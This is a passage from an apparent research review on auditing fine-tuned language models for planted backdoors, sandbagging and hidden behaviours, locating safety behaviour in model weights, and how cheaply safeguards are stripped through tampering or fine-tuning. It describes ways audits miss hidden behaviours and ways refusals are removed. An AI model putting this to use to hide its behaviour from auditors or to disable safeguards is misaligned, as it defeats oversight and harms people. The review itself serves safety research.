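This can reveal changes that never show up in the model's writing. Suppose fine-tuning raises the chance of "cake" in an unsuitable place from one in a billion to one in a million. The model will still almost never write the word there, but the word's score will have risen a lot. Kocher and colleagues compared their method with Minder's on models whose training data contained up to twice as much ordinary text as fine-tuning text. Kocher's method found more relevant tokens at every ratio, and an agent given those tokens made better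 guesses.

The method can also separate changes that fine-tuning introduced together. The researchers took a model that had learned false facts about baking and about comments in computer code, and grouped the tokens whose scores tended to rise in the same places. One group consisted of English and Chinese words about baking, another was mostly about code, and a third contained fragments of words in capital letters from the headings in the synthetic documents. On models with planted biases, a single pass found tokens related to about a third of the biases.

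Elias Kempf and colleagues similarly reported in 2026 that simple baselines built on language models can compete with methods that compare models feature by feature. Output comparisons need only a base model that uses the same tokens, so the better they work, the less confinement can add to an audit.

### Training a model to describe its own update

Other researchers have tried to get a fine-tuned model to describe what it has learned. Asking it directly doesn't work well, so in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel and colleagues train an extra adapter that makes the model give this description. They call the method Diff Interpretation Tuning.

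They started by making thousands of small updates with known contents. Each was a rank-1 adapter that made the model refer to a certain topic, but only when the prompt began with a secret code. For example, one model mentioned basketball whenever the user gave a "SEP code" beginning with 432. The researchers then trained a single rank-16 adapter, A, to name the topic of any of these updates. If ΔWᵢ is the i-th update and yᵢ is its topic, training minimises the average of

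−log P(yᵢ | "What topic were you trained on?"),

where the probability comes from the base model with both ΔWᵢ and A added to its weights. Only A changes during this training. An auditor can then add A to a new model and ask the same question.

Goel and colleagues trained A on 4,660 updates and tested it on 100 others. An AI judge scored each answer from 1, for an unrelated topic, to 5, for nearly the same topic. The average score on Qwen3-4B was 4.76. Another model, which guessed without the adapter from the answers to 20 ordinary questions, scored 1.38 because those questions didn't contain the code. An agent that could question the original and fine-tuned models side by side did worse, and raising its limit from 20 queries to 100 hardly helped.

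This experiment also includes the nearest thing to a controlled test of confinement. The researchers trained the same 100 hidden topics into the model again, with adapters of higher ranks and with full fine-tuning, and repeated the same audits:

| Audit method | Model | Rank 1 | Rank 64 | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Self-description adapter | Qwen3-4B | 4.76 | 4.79 | 2.75 |
| Self-description adapter | Gemma3-4B | 4.82 | 4.88 | 4.58 |
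| 20 questions without the code | Qwen3-4B | 1.38 | 1.69 | 1.39 |
| 20 questions without the code | Gemma3-4B | 1.55 | 1.48 | 1.55 |
| 20 questions with the code | Qwen3-4B | 4.73 | 4.66 | 4.53 |
| 20 questions with the code | Gemma3-4B | 4.62 | 4.72 | 4.68 |

Confinement made very little difference to an auditor who just asked questions. It did help the self-description adapter on Qwen3-4B, where its average score fell from 4.79 at rank 64 to 2.75 with full fine-tuning. On Gemma, the drop was small. The adapter's results on the fully fine-tuned Qwen models were also very uneven, as its answer received the top score for 31 of the 100 models and the bottom score for 43.

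The Qwen result is some of the best evidence that confinement can make a behaviour easier to find, but it has at least two other possible explanations. The self-description adapter was trained only on rank-1 updates, so the full fine-tunes were unlike its training data as well as unconfined. The full fine-tunes also used a learning rate a hundred times lower, so Qwen may have learned the topics less firmly. When the researchers included the code and asked a fully fine-tuned Qwen model a single question about its training topic, the score was 1.88, compared with 3.62 at rank 64. The results from the 20 questions with the code show that the behaviour was still there, but it may have been harder to bring out.

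Making the self-description adapter larger helped only slightly with full fine-tunes, so a lack of capacity probably wasn't the main problem. A better test would be to train another self-description adapter on fully fine-tuned models and see whether the gap remained. The table shows that reducing the rank from 64 to 1 did not improve the descriptions, so having fewer directions doesn't by itself explain why low-rank updates were easier to describe.

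The method had other weaknesses that confinement didn't fix. Goel and colleagues trained a version to report the secret code instead of the topic, and it failed on all 100 test updates for each of the five models they tried. An adapter trained to name topics was also nearly useless for summarising the news stories that other models had learned, scoring 1.25 compared with 4.22 for an adapter trained on that task.

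### Reporting unfamiliar behaviours

Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, tried to overcome this narrowness with a larger model and much more varied training. They trained their main adapter on nearly 600 fine-tuned versions of Llama 3.3 70B, with behaviours ranging from harmless quirks to backdoors and dangerous advice. They then used preference training to favour accurate reports over invented ones.

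The adapter also worked on AuditBench, whose models were not used to train it. It produced a correct description of the planted behaviour at least once for 50 of the 56 models. The AuditBench investigator succeeded in 59% of runs when given the adapter as a tool. Shenoy and colleagues report 53% for the next-best tool, but Sheshadri and colleagues report 58.0% for their best prompting tool, so the adapter's lead may be only about one percentage point.

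It also found behaviours that an auditor might never see in an ordinary conversation. Nine models had learned to comply with harmful requests written in a cipher while behaving normally in plain English. The adapter, together with a program that summarised its reports, identified the missing refusals at least once for seven of the nine, but never mentioned the cipher. In another model, which had learned to exploit dozens of biases in the system that scored its answers, the adapter reported 16 of 52 behaviours but not the overall aim behind them.

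The main problem is false reports. When the adapter was attached to the base model, it often described behaviours from its own training examples that the base model didn't have. Two other models had learned to underperform on purpose. The adapter reported this kind of behaviour in 33% of its answers about them, but also in 15.8% of its answers about AuditBench models that didn't have it. An auditor would need a good estimate of the normal rate of false reports before drawing conclusions from the difference.

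Introspection adapters also reveal behaviours added by an update more reliably than behaviours the base model already had. Shenoy and colleagues took two AuditBench behaviours and trained new adapters on base models that already had them. The adapters revealed these behaviours 8% and 10% of the time, compared with 22% and 26% when a later update added them. This is a drawback for confinement, because freezing weights preserves any faults already in them.

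The introspection adapter was trained on LoRA updates, and the AuditBench updates were also LoRA. The 59% success rate therefore comes from confined models and doesn't show how well the method would work after full fine-tuning.

### When the same tool meets a different adapter

In *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026) found that introspection adapters can be unreliable even when every update is a LoRA adapter. They tested an introspection adapter on versions of Qwen3-14B with seven hidden behaviours, and on a control model with none. They asked each model 100 general questions, such as whether there was anything unusual about its answers, and sampled five replies to each. A question counted as a hit if at least one reply described the target behaviour.

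The hit rate ranged from 1.00 for a model that slips French phrases into English answers to 0.00 for one that switches to French completely. The researchers then retrained some of the behaviours with a different LoRA recipe. The first recipe in this table matches the one that produced the introspection adapter's training examples. The second has a higher rank and a larger scaling constant, and leaves out the last layers.

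| Hidden behaviour | Rank 16, all layers | Rank 64, without the last layers |
|---|---:|---:|
| Inserts French phrases | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| Switches to French | 0.13 | 0.00 |
| Gives confident false answers | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| Gives harmful advice | 0.34 | 0.37 |
| Brings up German nationalism | 0.00 | 0.33 |

For the inserted French phrases, changing the recipe alone cut the hit rate from perfect to almost zero. When Kutsyk and Zieliński restored the missing layers and kept everything else the same, the hit rate was still only 0.04, so the missing layers didn't cause the drop. The remaining possible causes are the rank and the scaling constant, which they didn't vary separately.

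But a lower rank was not always better. The model that brought up German nationalism had a hit rate of 0.33 with the higher-rank recipe and zero with the lower-rank one. So an auditor can't assume a reporting tool will work just because an update is small. Matching the recipe that the tool learned from may help, as it did with the French phrases, but it doesn't guarantee success.

When the introspection adapter missed a behaviour completely, it described a different one instead. For the model that switched to French, at least 99% of the adapter's replies described a distinctive behaviour other than the target. An auditor would have come away with a confident and wrong account of a fairly simple update.

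### Training a reporter for each model

Kutsyk and Zieliński's alternative, called SAR, trains a new reporting adapter for every model under audit. It requires the data used to fine-tune that model. First, it finds a direction, v, that represents the behaviour by subtracting the model's average activity on ordinary prompts from its average activity on the fine-tuning data. It then trains the reporting adapter to answer general questions about the model's behaviour while keeping the model's activity pointed partly along v. The training loss has three terms:

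L = L_text + λ_A L_behaviour + λ_S L_stability.

The first term keeps the answers close to normal replies, and the second aligns the activity with v. The third discourages the model from acting out the behaviour, such as answering in French when it should explain in English that it switches to French. The constants λ_A and λ_S weight the last two terms. Removing any of the three terms made the reports fail.

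SAR's hit rate averaged 0.66 across the eight models and never fell below 0.10, while the introspection adapter's averaged 0.39. SAR was also less sensitive to the LoRA recipe. For the inserted French phrases, its hit rate stayed between 0.61 and 0.81 in all versions tested. However, 29% of its replies still contained invented behaviours, about half the introspection adapter's rate of 59%.

An auditor who has the fine-tuning data can often learn a lot by reading it, so SAR is most useful when a model has learned something the data doesn't make obvious. One test model was trained only to give false answers to trivia questions, but it went on to give false answers more generally. An AI judge found that 420 of SAR's 500 replies described this broader habit. That figure is probably too high, because human raters who checked replies from the three tests of this kind agreed with only about 30%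 of the judge's "broad" labels.

Kutsyk and Zieliński provide better evidence that SAR isn't merely summarising the data. They stopped one training run at several points and made a reporting adapter for each. The fine-tuning data were the same every time. The hit rate was at most 0.08 while the model had barely learned to switch to French, but rose above 0.50 once it had mostly learned the behaviour.

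The main comparison used only LoRA fine-tunes, so SAR's robustness across training recipes hasn't yet been shown for full fine-tuning. The method doesn't seem to require a low-rank update, though, because it finds the behaviour from the model's activity rather than from the change in its weights.

### The missing controlled comparison

None of these studies appears to have trained the same behaviours with and without confinement and then audited both kinds of model with equally well-prepared tools. Goel and colleagues came closest, but they had trained their tool only on rank-1 updates. Petrowitsch and colleagues trained one backdoor both ways but looked for a word chosen in advance. The WeightWatch tests used different training data for the two kinds of model, and TopKLoRA's search requires prompts containing the trigger.

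AuditBench could supply the behaviours for a fairer test. Researchers would train each behaviour into two copies of the same model, one with a rank-64 adapter and the other with full fine-tuning, using the same data. They would then adjust the training until both copies showed the behaviour equally often, and give both the same training against confessing. If an auditing tool had to be trained, they would train one version on confined updates and another on unconfined ones. The auditor would also need the original model's weights.

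Such a test should include behaviours hidden within broad post-training data as well as narrow fine-tunes. Otherwise, the traces that Minder and colleagues found might make confined and unconfined models so easy to audit that confinement would make no difference.

The existing experiments do point to one practical advantage of confinement: cheap practice material. Many adapters can share one frozen copy of the base model, so Goel and colleagues could train several at once. Each of their rank-1 updates to Qwen3-4B took about 29 seconds of computing time and cost less than two cents, and all 4,660 cost roughly $75. At 16 bits per weight, the adapters would take up around 20 gigabytes, while 4,660 complete copies of the model would need about 37 terabytes.

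Goel and colleagues' self-description adapter improved with more training examples, scoring 2.32 out of 5 with 36 example updates and 4.49 with 582. A developer who always used the same adapter format could give auditors thousands of labelled examples in that format. But the developer would have to keep using the same training recipe, since an auditing tool that works perfectly on one LoRA adapter can fail on another that teaches the same behaviour.

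## Whether safety behaviour occupies a small part of the weights

The objection to confinement is based on the assumption that a model's safeguards could end up in a small, easily located part of its weights. Several groups have looked for such a part in ordinary models, where post-training can change any weight. If refusals already sit in one small place, confining safety training to that place should have little downside. Otherwise, confinement would impose an arrangement that training doesn't normally produce.

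### Three claims about location

The claim that safety is located in a part S of the model can be about what happens without S, what S can do by itself, or what else S does. Let B be the share of harmful requests the model refuses, and A its score on tests of general ability.

- S is necessary if disabling it brings B down to about zero.
- S is sufficient if S alone gives about the same B as the whole model.
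- S is specific to safety if disabling it leaves A about the same.

The TopKLoRA study tested its backdoor circuits for necessity and sufficiency in much the same way. Switching off the rest of the adapter still left a working base model.

Switching off everything outside S would usually leave the model unable to write a sentence. A fairer test is to copy S from a safety-trained model into its base model and check whether the base model then refuses the same requests. This test is also the closest to confinement, because it shows whether post-training could have produced the refusals by changing only S.

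### The safety weights in Llama 2-Chat

Much of this research builds on *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications* (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2024). They estimated how much each weight in the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2-Chat contributed to refusing harmful requests and to answering ordinary ones. They classed a weight as safety-critical if it ranked high for refusals but not for ordinary answers. They also identified safety-critical directions in each weight matrix, excluding any overlap with the directions for ordinary answers.

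They then disabled the selected part and measured the share of 100 harmful requests that the model no longer refused, along with its average accuracy on six language and reasoning tests. With less than 3% of the weights disabled, that share rose from zero to over 0.9, while accuracy stayed above 0.5, compared with 0.58 originally. Removing fewer than 100 of the 4,096 directions in each matrix, or about 2.5%, had a similar effect. In one such case, compliance with plain harmful requests reached 0.71 and accuracy was still 0.58.

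Guessing would score about 0.375 on average across the six tests, because three offer two possible answers and three offer four. A drop in accuracy from 0.58 to 0.50 therefore removes nearly two-fifths of the model's margin over guessing. The case with an accuracy of 0.58 is better evidence that the part was specific to safety than the case with 0.50.

Disabling the weights that mattered most for refusals, without sparing those also used for other tasks, cut accuracy to about 0.35. Removing just the most important safety direction from each matrix cut it to 0.38. Both scores are close to chance. Wei and colleagues point out that a model in this state may stop refusing simply because it can no longer write properly. Their measure counts any answer without a refusal phrase as compliance, including nonsense.

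The 3% therefore excludes the weights that refusals share with general ability, so it doesn't include everything that refusing requires. In a seven-billion-weight model, it still comes to about 200 million weights, roughly 12 times as many as in the rank-16 attention adapters described earlier.

Wei and colleagues also trained classifiers on the activity of the model's 1,024 attention heads. For more than half of the heads, the classifier separated harmful from harmless instructions with over 95% accuracy. But the heads with the most accurate classifiers had less to do with producing refusals than the safety-critical weights did. An auditor can therefore detect harmful instructions from the activity of a part of the model that has little effect on how the model responds to them.

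### Freezing the safety weights

If a small set of weights produced the refusals, freezing those weights should keep later training from weakening them. Wei and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning the 7-billion-parameter model on ordinary instructions, which other researchers had found could weaken refusals. In each run, they froze a different number of the weights that ranked highest for safety. The table shows the share of harmful requests that the model didn't refuse afterward.

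| Share of weights frozen | 10 training examples | 50 examples | 100 examples |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 0.53 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| 29% | 0.38 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| 48% | 0.34 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| 67% | 0.23 | 0.85 | 0.89 |

Freezing weights helped only when there was very little training. With 100 training examples, freezing two-thirds of the weights lowered harmful compliance only from 0.94 to 0.89, even though the frozen weights included far more than the 3% that had seemed critical.

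Wei and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning creates new routes around the original safety mechanism. This fits the earlier example, in which a frozen unit's output changes because a trained layer changes its input. Even if a model needs a certain part to refuse requests, freezing that part may not preserve the refusals when the rest of the model changes.

### A search for safety directions

Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) reached a much more sceptical conclusion in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*. They tested five Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, looking for a subspace (a set of directions and all their combinations) specific to safety.

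They began with the alignment update, the difference between a developer's aligned model and its base model, and took its SVD. They kept the k strongest output directions as the columns of a matrix Uₖ. They then fine-tuned the aligned model separately on 20,000 maths problems and on 4,000 harmful answers. If ΔW is the update from one of these runs, its projection is

UₖUₖᵀΔW.

Projecting ΔW onto the chosen directions keeps the part that lies along them and discards the rest. For example, if an arrow goes 3 steps east and 4 steps north, projecting it onto the east direction leaves 3 steps east. That keeps 9/25, or 36%, of its squared length.

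If the strongest alignment directions were specific to safety, the harmful update should have a larger share of its squared magnitude along them than the maths update. Keeping only those directions should also preserve harmful behaviour better than maths performance. Ponkshe and colleagues found no such difference in magnitude. The share of squared magnitude retained rose steadily as they kept more directions, and it was about the same for both updates and for randomly chosen directions.

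The strongest directions affected behaviour more than random ones, but they strengthened both kinds of training. The table shows the results of keeping half of the possible directions. Maths is accuracy on grade-school problems, and an AI judge scored harmfulness from 1 to 5.

| Model | Maths, random half | Maths, strongest half | Harmfulness, random half | Harmfulness, strongest half |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
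| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.23 | 0.25 | 3.37 | 3.51 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.53 | 0.55 | 1.78 | 1.92 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.64 | 0.65 | 1.62 | 1.81 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.74 | 0.76 | 1.53 | 1.66 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.25 | 0.26 | 2.09 | 2.61 |

Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that these are directions in which almost any training has a large effect. The effects aren't entirely even, though. In Llama 2 7B, the complete updates raised maths accuracy from 0.20 to 0.30 and harmfulness from 1.74 to 3.41. The strongest half produced 52% of the increase in harmfulness, compared with 21% for a random half. For maths, the figures were 60% and 50%. The wider gap for harmfulness might reflect something specific to safety, but the maths gap is only one percentage point of accuracy, which is too small to be sure.

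They also tried to filter out harmful learning. They trained models on a mixture of 80% maths and 20% harmful examples, then removed the alignment directions from the update. This reduced maths ability along with harmfulness.

The safety directions might not have been among the strongest in the alignment update, so the team also measured how much the main directions of different updates overlapped. Alignment and harmful training change safety in opposite ways, so if they shared a safety subspace, their updates should overlap more than others do. Instead, the harmful update overlapped most with the maths update. The main results held for models trained only on safe answers, for a model trained with DPO, and when the team projected one layer at a time.

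### How far the two papers conflict

The teams disagree partly because they looked for different things. Wei's 3% consists of individual weights scattered through the matrices. A scattered set can have full rank, like the random 1% of weights in the earlier comparison of updates. It doesn't have to align with any small group of directions, so a search for a subspace could miss it completely.

Wei's 2.5% of directions is harder to reconcile with Ponkshe's result, but the two teams examined different directions. Wei's team subtracted what its directions shared with general ability, while Ponkshe's team used the strongest directions of the alignment update as they were. Neither team tested whether harmful fine-tuning changes the model along Wei's directions.

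Ponkshe and colleagues also set a stricter standard than Wei and colleagues. They require the subspace to contain nearly all safety-related updates and exclude nearly all others. Wei and colleagues required only that disabling the part should damage refusals much more than accuracy, so a part of one trained model can meet their standard even if later training affects safety through other parts. Ponkshe and colleagues accept that researchers can find directions that control refusals in a particular model, but say that this doesn't establish a stable safety subspace.

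The experiments agree that the directions most important for safety also matter for other abilities, and that protecting a chosen region doesn't reliably protect safety behaviour. The remaining dispute is whether anything specific to safety is left after subtracting the shared parts, which six multiple-choice tests can measure only coarsely.

### More demanding tests of specificity

Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, tested a wider range of abilities. They compared their own method of removing refusals, which disabled weights that held back harmful answers, with Wei's earlier method, which disabled 2,600 times as many weights. Wei's method left Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct fluent but bad at explaining why requests were harmful. For example, the model attributed the harm in a request about pirated software to the ambiguity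 of the phrase "pirate software". The larger set of weights was therefore less specific to refusing than general accuracy scores would suggest.

One study mainly examined models' ability to write a harmful answer once a jailbreak, a technique for getting past safeguards, has overcome the refusal. In Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, disabling 0.0005–0.001% of the weights greatly reduced this ability. In the 8-billion-parameter model, that is about 40,000 to 80,000 weights. Disabling the same number of randomly chosen weights with similar magnitudes had almost no effect.

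The weights that supported harmful answers were largely different from those that supported refusals, and disabling either set left the other behaviour intact. Refusals depended on a short run of neighbouring layers, while harmful answers depended on weights spread more widely through the network. "Safety behaviour" therefore covers at least two things, which an auditor may need to look for in different places.

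Orgad and colleagues say they have shown that these weights are necessary but not sufficient, since a model with only these weights would collapse. Disabling the weights also raised Llama 3.1 8B's refusal rate on harmless questions about financial advice from 2.3% to 70.1%, so they are not entirely specific to harm. The general benchmarks showed a drop in instruction following but did not reveal most of this damage.

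Training also seems to affect how separate the harmful-answer weights are. Without losing more than five percentage points on a trivia test, the team could reduce harmfulness by at most 47.5% in the pretrained Llama 3.1 8B, but by 92.2% in the post-trained version. In OLMo-3-7B, whose developers released checkpoints from each stage of training, the largest change came with preference training. With refusals disabled and a ten-point loss of trivia accuracy allowed, the team could reduce harmfulness by at most 38.5% after supervised fine-tuning and 94.1% after preference training (DPO). The training also changed in other ways between stages, so this doesn't prove that preference training caused the increase.

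Model size may matter too. In the Qwen2.5 family, the team couldn't separate harmful answers from general ability in the 1.5-billion-parameter model, and the separation was clearest in the 14- and 32-billion-parameter models. Ponkshe and colleagues worked with models of 7 billion parameters or fewer, so they might have found more separation in larger ones.

### Safety neurons and attention heads

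Studies of individual neurons and attention heads mostly test whether they are necessary for safety behaviour. *Who Transfers Safety?* (2026) reports that disabling a model's safety neurons sharply increased harmful compliance in several languages, while disabling random neurons had a negligible effect. The model's safeguards also tended to be weaker in languages for which it had fewer of these neurons. *SafeSeek* (2026) describes an earlier method that disables one head at a time and measures how much the probability of a refusal falls. This method attributed much of the safety behaviour to a small set of heads.

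Parts of a model that affect only safety are harder to find. *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* (2024) found that safety neurons were sparse and consistent between trials, but overlapped heavily with neurons for helpfulness. The models were trained with (IA)³, which confines training to a small set of parameters, and the paper notes that full fine-tuning might give different results.

Developers may also be able to choose how concentrated the safeguards are. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads* (2025) started with models whose safety depended on a few attention heads and used a training method, AHD, to spread it across many more. If ordinary training concentrates safety in a few heads, that results from the training method rather than from anything fixed about refusals.

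### Copying refusals into a base model

In *Localizing Safety Alignment*, Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026) tested whether some of a model's weights are enough to produce safety behaviour. They copied weights from safety-trained models into matching models without the safety training. Their larger test used RealSafe-R1-7B, a safety-trained version of a DeepSeek reasoning model. They chose 100 harmful prompts that the safety-trained model refused and the original answered, so copying every weight would produce 100 refusals.

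| Weights copied | Refusals out of 100 |
|---|---:|
| All attention matrices | 8 |
| All MLP matrices | 61 |
| First half of the layers | 24 |
| Second half of the layers | 44 |
| MLP matrices in layers 8–11 | 13 |

Zong and colleagues conclude that the MLP matrices carry most of the refusal behaviour. But in this architecture the MLP matrices have about seven times as many weights as the attention matrices, so copying either set produced about the same number of refusals per weight. Copying the two sets separately produced only 69 refusals in total. The remaining refusals presumably needed trained weights of both kinds.

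Layers 8–11 were the strongest of the seven four-layer MLP blocks, but they transferred only 13 refusals, even though they contain over 800 million MLP weights, about a tenth of the model. Adding blocks one at a time raised the count to 64 with six blocks, but adding the seventh lowered it to 61. A block's contribution evidently depends on which other trained blocks are present.

The copied weights weren't specific to harmful requests either. With all the MLP matrices copied, the model also refused 33 of 100 harmless prompts. The researchers chose these prompts to expose unnecessary refusals, so this isn't an estimate of the rate in ordinary use. In the second pair of models, based on Llama 3.1 8B, no single block transferred more than 2 refusals out of 30.

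*When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026) found that signals distinguishing harmful from harmless prompts were strongest in the late layers of Llama, Qwen and Gemma models. This can still be consistent with Zong's result, because weights in the middle of a network can start a process that becomes easiest to detect later. An auditor looking for the strongest signal might therefore examine different layers from one looking for the weights that transfer refusals.

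### Training safety into a small part

In *SafeEvo*, Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026) found small refusal circuits in models before safety training, including the pretrained Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. Each circuit is a set of MLP units containing less than 1% of the model's parameters. Disabling Llama's circuit cut its refusal rate from 55% to zero, while disabling a random set of the same size cut it to 38%. Disabling Qwen's circuit cut its rate from 61% to 0.6%, but disabling a random set also cut it considerably, to 23%.

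Yu and colleagues also switched off all the MLP units outside each circuit, and the resulting models refused every harmful request in the test. This is weaker evidence than it seems that the circuits are sufficient for refusal, because all the attention weights stayed on. The test also contained only harmful requests, so a damaged model that refused everything would have passed. The intact pretrained Llama had refused just 48% of the same kind of request.

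Like the TopKLoRA circuits, these aren't unique. Independent searches of the same model found circuits that shared only 26% of their combined units. For two circuits of equal size, that means each shares about 41% of its units with the other.

Yu and colleagues then ran one of the few direct tests of confined safety training. They trained adapters that could change only the refusal circuit, and compared them with adapters confined to an equal number of randomly chosen units. The table shows how often the models complied with harmful requests. The figures for the two trained conditions are averages over four runs.

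| Model | Before safety training | Random units trained | Refusal circuit trained |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama-3-8B | 50.3% | 20.3% | 5.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34.0% | 19.8% | 11.3% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 39.6% | 12.6% | 5.4% |

Training the circuit clearly worked better, but training random units still gave roughly 60–80% of the improvement. A developer can therefore teach many refusals by changing a small part of a model, without first finding the units that already produce refusals. The random sets had as many units in each matrix as the circuit did, so the experiment doesn't show whether the choice of layers matters.

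The confined models also refused fewer harmless requests than models trained with ordinary LoRA. After supervised training, Llama refused 1.6% of them when only its circuit was trained and 18.8% with ordinary LoRA. But the confined Llama also complied with more harmful requests worded to resemble harmless ones. It complied with 62.0% of these, compared with 64.5% before training and 50.5% with ordinary LoRA. After preference training, confinement gave slightly better results than ordinary LoRA on these disguised requests for Llama and Mistral, but much worse ones for Qwen, which complied with 36.0% of them instead of 1.0%.

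## Whether confinement makes safeguards easier to remove

If a developer can teach a model many of its refusals by training a small part of its weights, anyone who wants to remove those refusals has fewer weights to target. But people already strip safeguards easily from models without confined post-training, so the strength of this objection depends on how much easier confinement would make it.

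### What removal costs without confinement

*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, against nine kinds of tampering. It scored answers to harmful requests from 0, for no help, to 1, for specific and convincing help. It counted only tampering that lowered a model's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, by no more than a tenth. All 21 models scored above 0.74 for harmful help after at least one kind of tampering. These models had at most 8 billion parameters, but preliminary tests on models with 32 and 70 billion gave scores of 0.86 to 0.93.

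An attacker can undo safeguards with a low-rank update even if the developer's update was not low-rank. Fine-tuning every weight on harmful data gave an average score of 0.82, and fine-tuning with LoRA, which restricts the update to low rank, gave 0.81.

Removing safeguards is also cheap. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) reports that Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B for less than $200 of computing. Many people don't need to spend even that, because others share models they have already modified. According to Stokel-Walker's *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (2026), the platform had more than 6,500 models in July 2026 that were labeled as having had their safeguards removed. In a pilot test of such models, the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point found almost no guardrails left.

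### How well tamper-resistant training holds up

Some researchers train models to withstand tampering, so far with little success. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that harmful fine-tuning consistently undoes leading safety methods within dozens of training steps. Papers that introduce new defences often report resistance to thousands of training examples or more, but when other researchers tested these defences, the best lasted only several hundred steps. An attacker might need only minutes and tens of dollars to run even thousands of steps.

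Hossain and colleagues applied seven defences to each of three 8-billion-parameter models. On the two that had already been post-trained, four of the defences changed average harmfulness after malicious tampering by 0.04 or less. Two others cut the Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores from 0.38–0.46 to 0.07–0.09, about what guessing would give, and harmfulness after tampering was still at least 0.70. The seventh, TAR, lowered average harmfulness from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two. A version of TAR released by its developers lowered worst-case harmfulness from 0.88 to 0.76, but its MMLU-Pro score before tampering was 0.18, compared with 0.45 for the undefended model.

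Defences did better against a deliberately weakened attack. After careful tuning, one called Booster reduced Qwen3-8B's harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07. Every tuned defence still left a score of at least 0.82 against the full-strength attack.

An open-weight model therefore has little protection that confinement could remove. That could change if tamper-resistant training improves. Such training makes harmful retraining slow or ineffective, but it doesn't help if someone can remove the safeguards without retraining.

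### Someone who downloads the weights

How much confinement helps a downloader remove safeguards depends on how the developer packages the update. If a separate adapter holds all of post-training, a downloader who leaves it out gets only the base model, which the developer may have published anyway.

A separate adapter for safety alone is riskier. Mou, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace*, propose such adapters as "plug-and-play" patches. They added adapters to models that were already assistants and trained them only on safe responses to jailbreak prompts. They compared this with fine-tuning every weight on a mixture of safety and general data. In the table, jailbreak success is the share of attacks in the WildJailbreak test that worked, and maths is the score on MATH-500.

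| Model | Measure | Original | Full fine-tuning, mixed data | LoRA, safety data only |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Jailbreak success | 40.05% | 16.25% | 7.80% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Maths | 71.2% | 61.4% | 70.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Jailbreak success | 18.30% | 15.30% | 0.45% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Maths | 45.8% | 42.0% | 45.6% |
| Mistral 7B | Jailbreak success | 56.70% | 29.35% | 7.15% |
| Mistral 7B | Maths | 10.0% | 14.4% | 12.6% |

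LoRA gave the better balance, though the comparison was mixed with DPO. Mou and colleagues attribute the result to the adapter's update lying mostly at right angles to the directions the model already uses, so that it barely disturbs other abilities. This also helps an attacker, who can leave out the patch and get back the original assistant with all of its abilities. The original assistant still has its own refusals, however, so jailbreaks against Qwen would succeed about 40% of the time rather than always.

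Once the adapter is merged into the weights, nobody can remove it just by leaving out its file. Merging also partly hides a private base model, but Horwitz, Kahana and Hoshen (2024), in *Recovering the Pre-Fine-Tuning Weights of Generative Models*, recovered a model's original weights from several merged LoRA fine-tunes of it. This recoverability is a drawback of low-rank confinement, but only for developers who release several versions of a model and want to keep its base private.

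A downloader could also retrain the merged model like any ordinary one. There is little direct evidence on whether retraining removes confined safeguards sooner than unconfined ones. The closest evidence comes from unlearning, which tries to remove knowledge or tendencies from a trained model. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) compared unlearning by full fine-tuning with unlearning by LoRA at ranks from 8 to 64. Retraining reversed the change in the same pattern each time, and the strongest directions in the model's activity recovered most. *RepSelect* (2026) confines unlearning to a chosen set of directions and withstood retraining better than five other methods across five datasets and three models. An attack designed with knowledge of the defence did worse than ordinary retraining. A confined change can therefore be fairly durable if the developer chooses its location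 well, although refusals might behave differently from unlearned material.

The sturdiest safeguard may be filtering dangerous material out of the pretraining data, which doesn't depend on post-training. The University of Oxford (2025) describes a study in which models trained on filtered data did as well on standard tasks as unfiltered ones. According to Casper and colleagues, filtering out a whole scientific domain gives lasting protection, but filtering doesn't reliably instil simple tendencies such as refusing harmful requests. A filtered model can still answer dangerous questions if the user supplies a relevant textbook or paper. Confinement doesn't weaken this safeguard, because removing an adapter can't restore knowledge that the frozen weights never contained.

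### A customer of a fine-tuning service

Some companies let customers fine-tune a model by sending training examples. The customers can use the resulting model but don't receive its weights, so they can't remove the company's adapter, even if it is separate from the rest of the model. They can only train against the safeguards, which is cheap when post-training hasn't been confined. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) cites a 2024 result in which researchers compromised a model's safeguards through OpenAI's service for less than $0.20.

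Customers can also weaken a model's safeguards by accident. In TamperBench, fine-tuning Llama-3-8B-Instruct on harmless data gave it an average harmfulness score of 0.35, compared with 0.85 for malicious tampering. *SaLoRA* (2025) reports that ordinary LoRA weakened the safeguards of every kind of model tested, even with harmless data, so confining customers to an adapter is not enough on its own to protect the safeguards.

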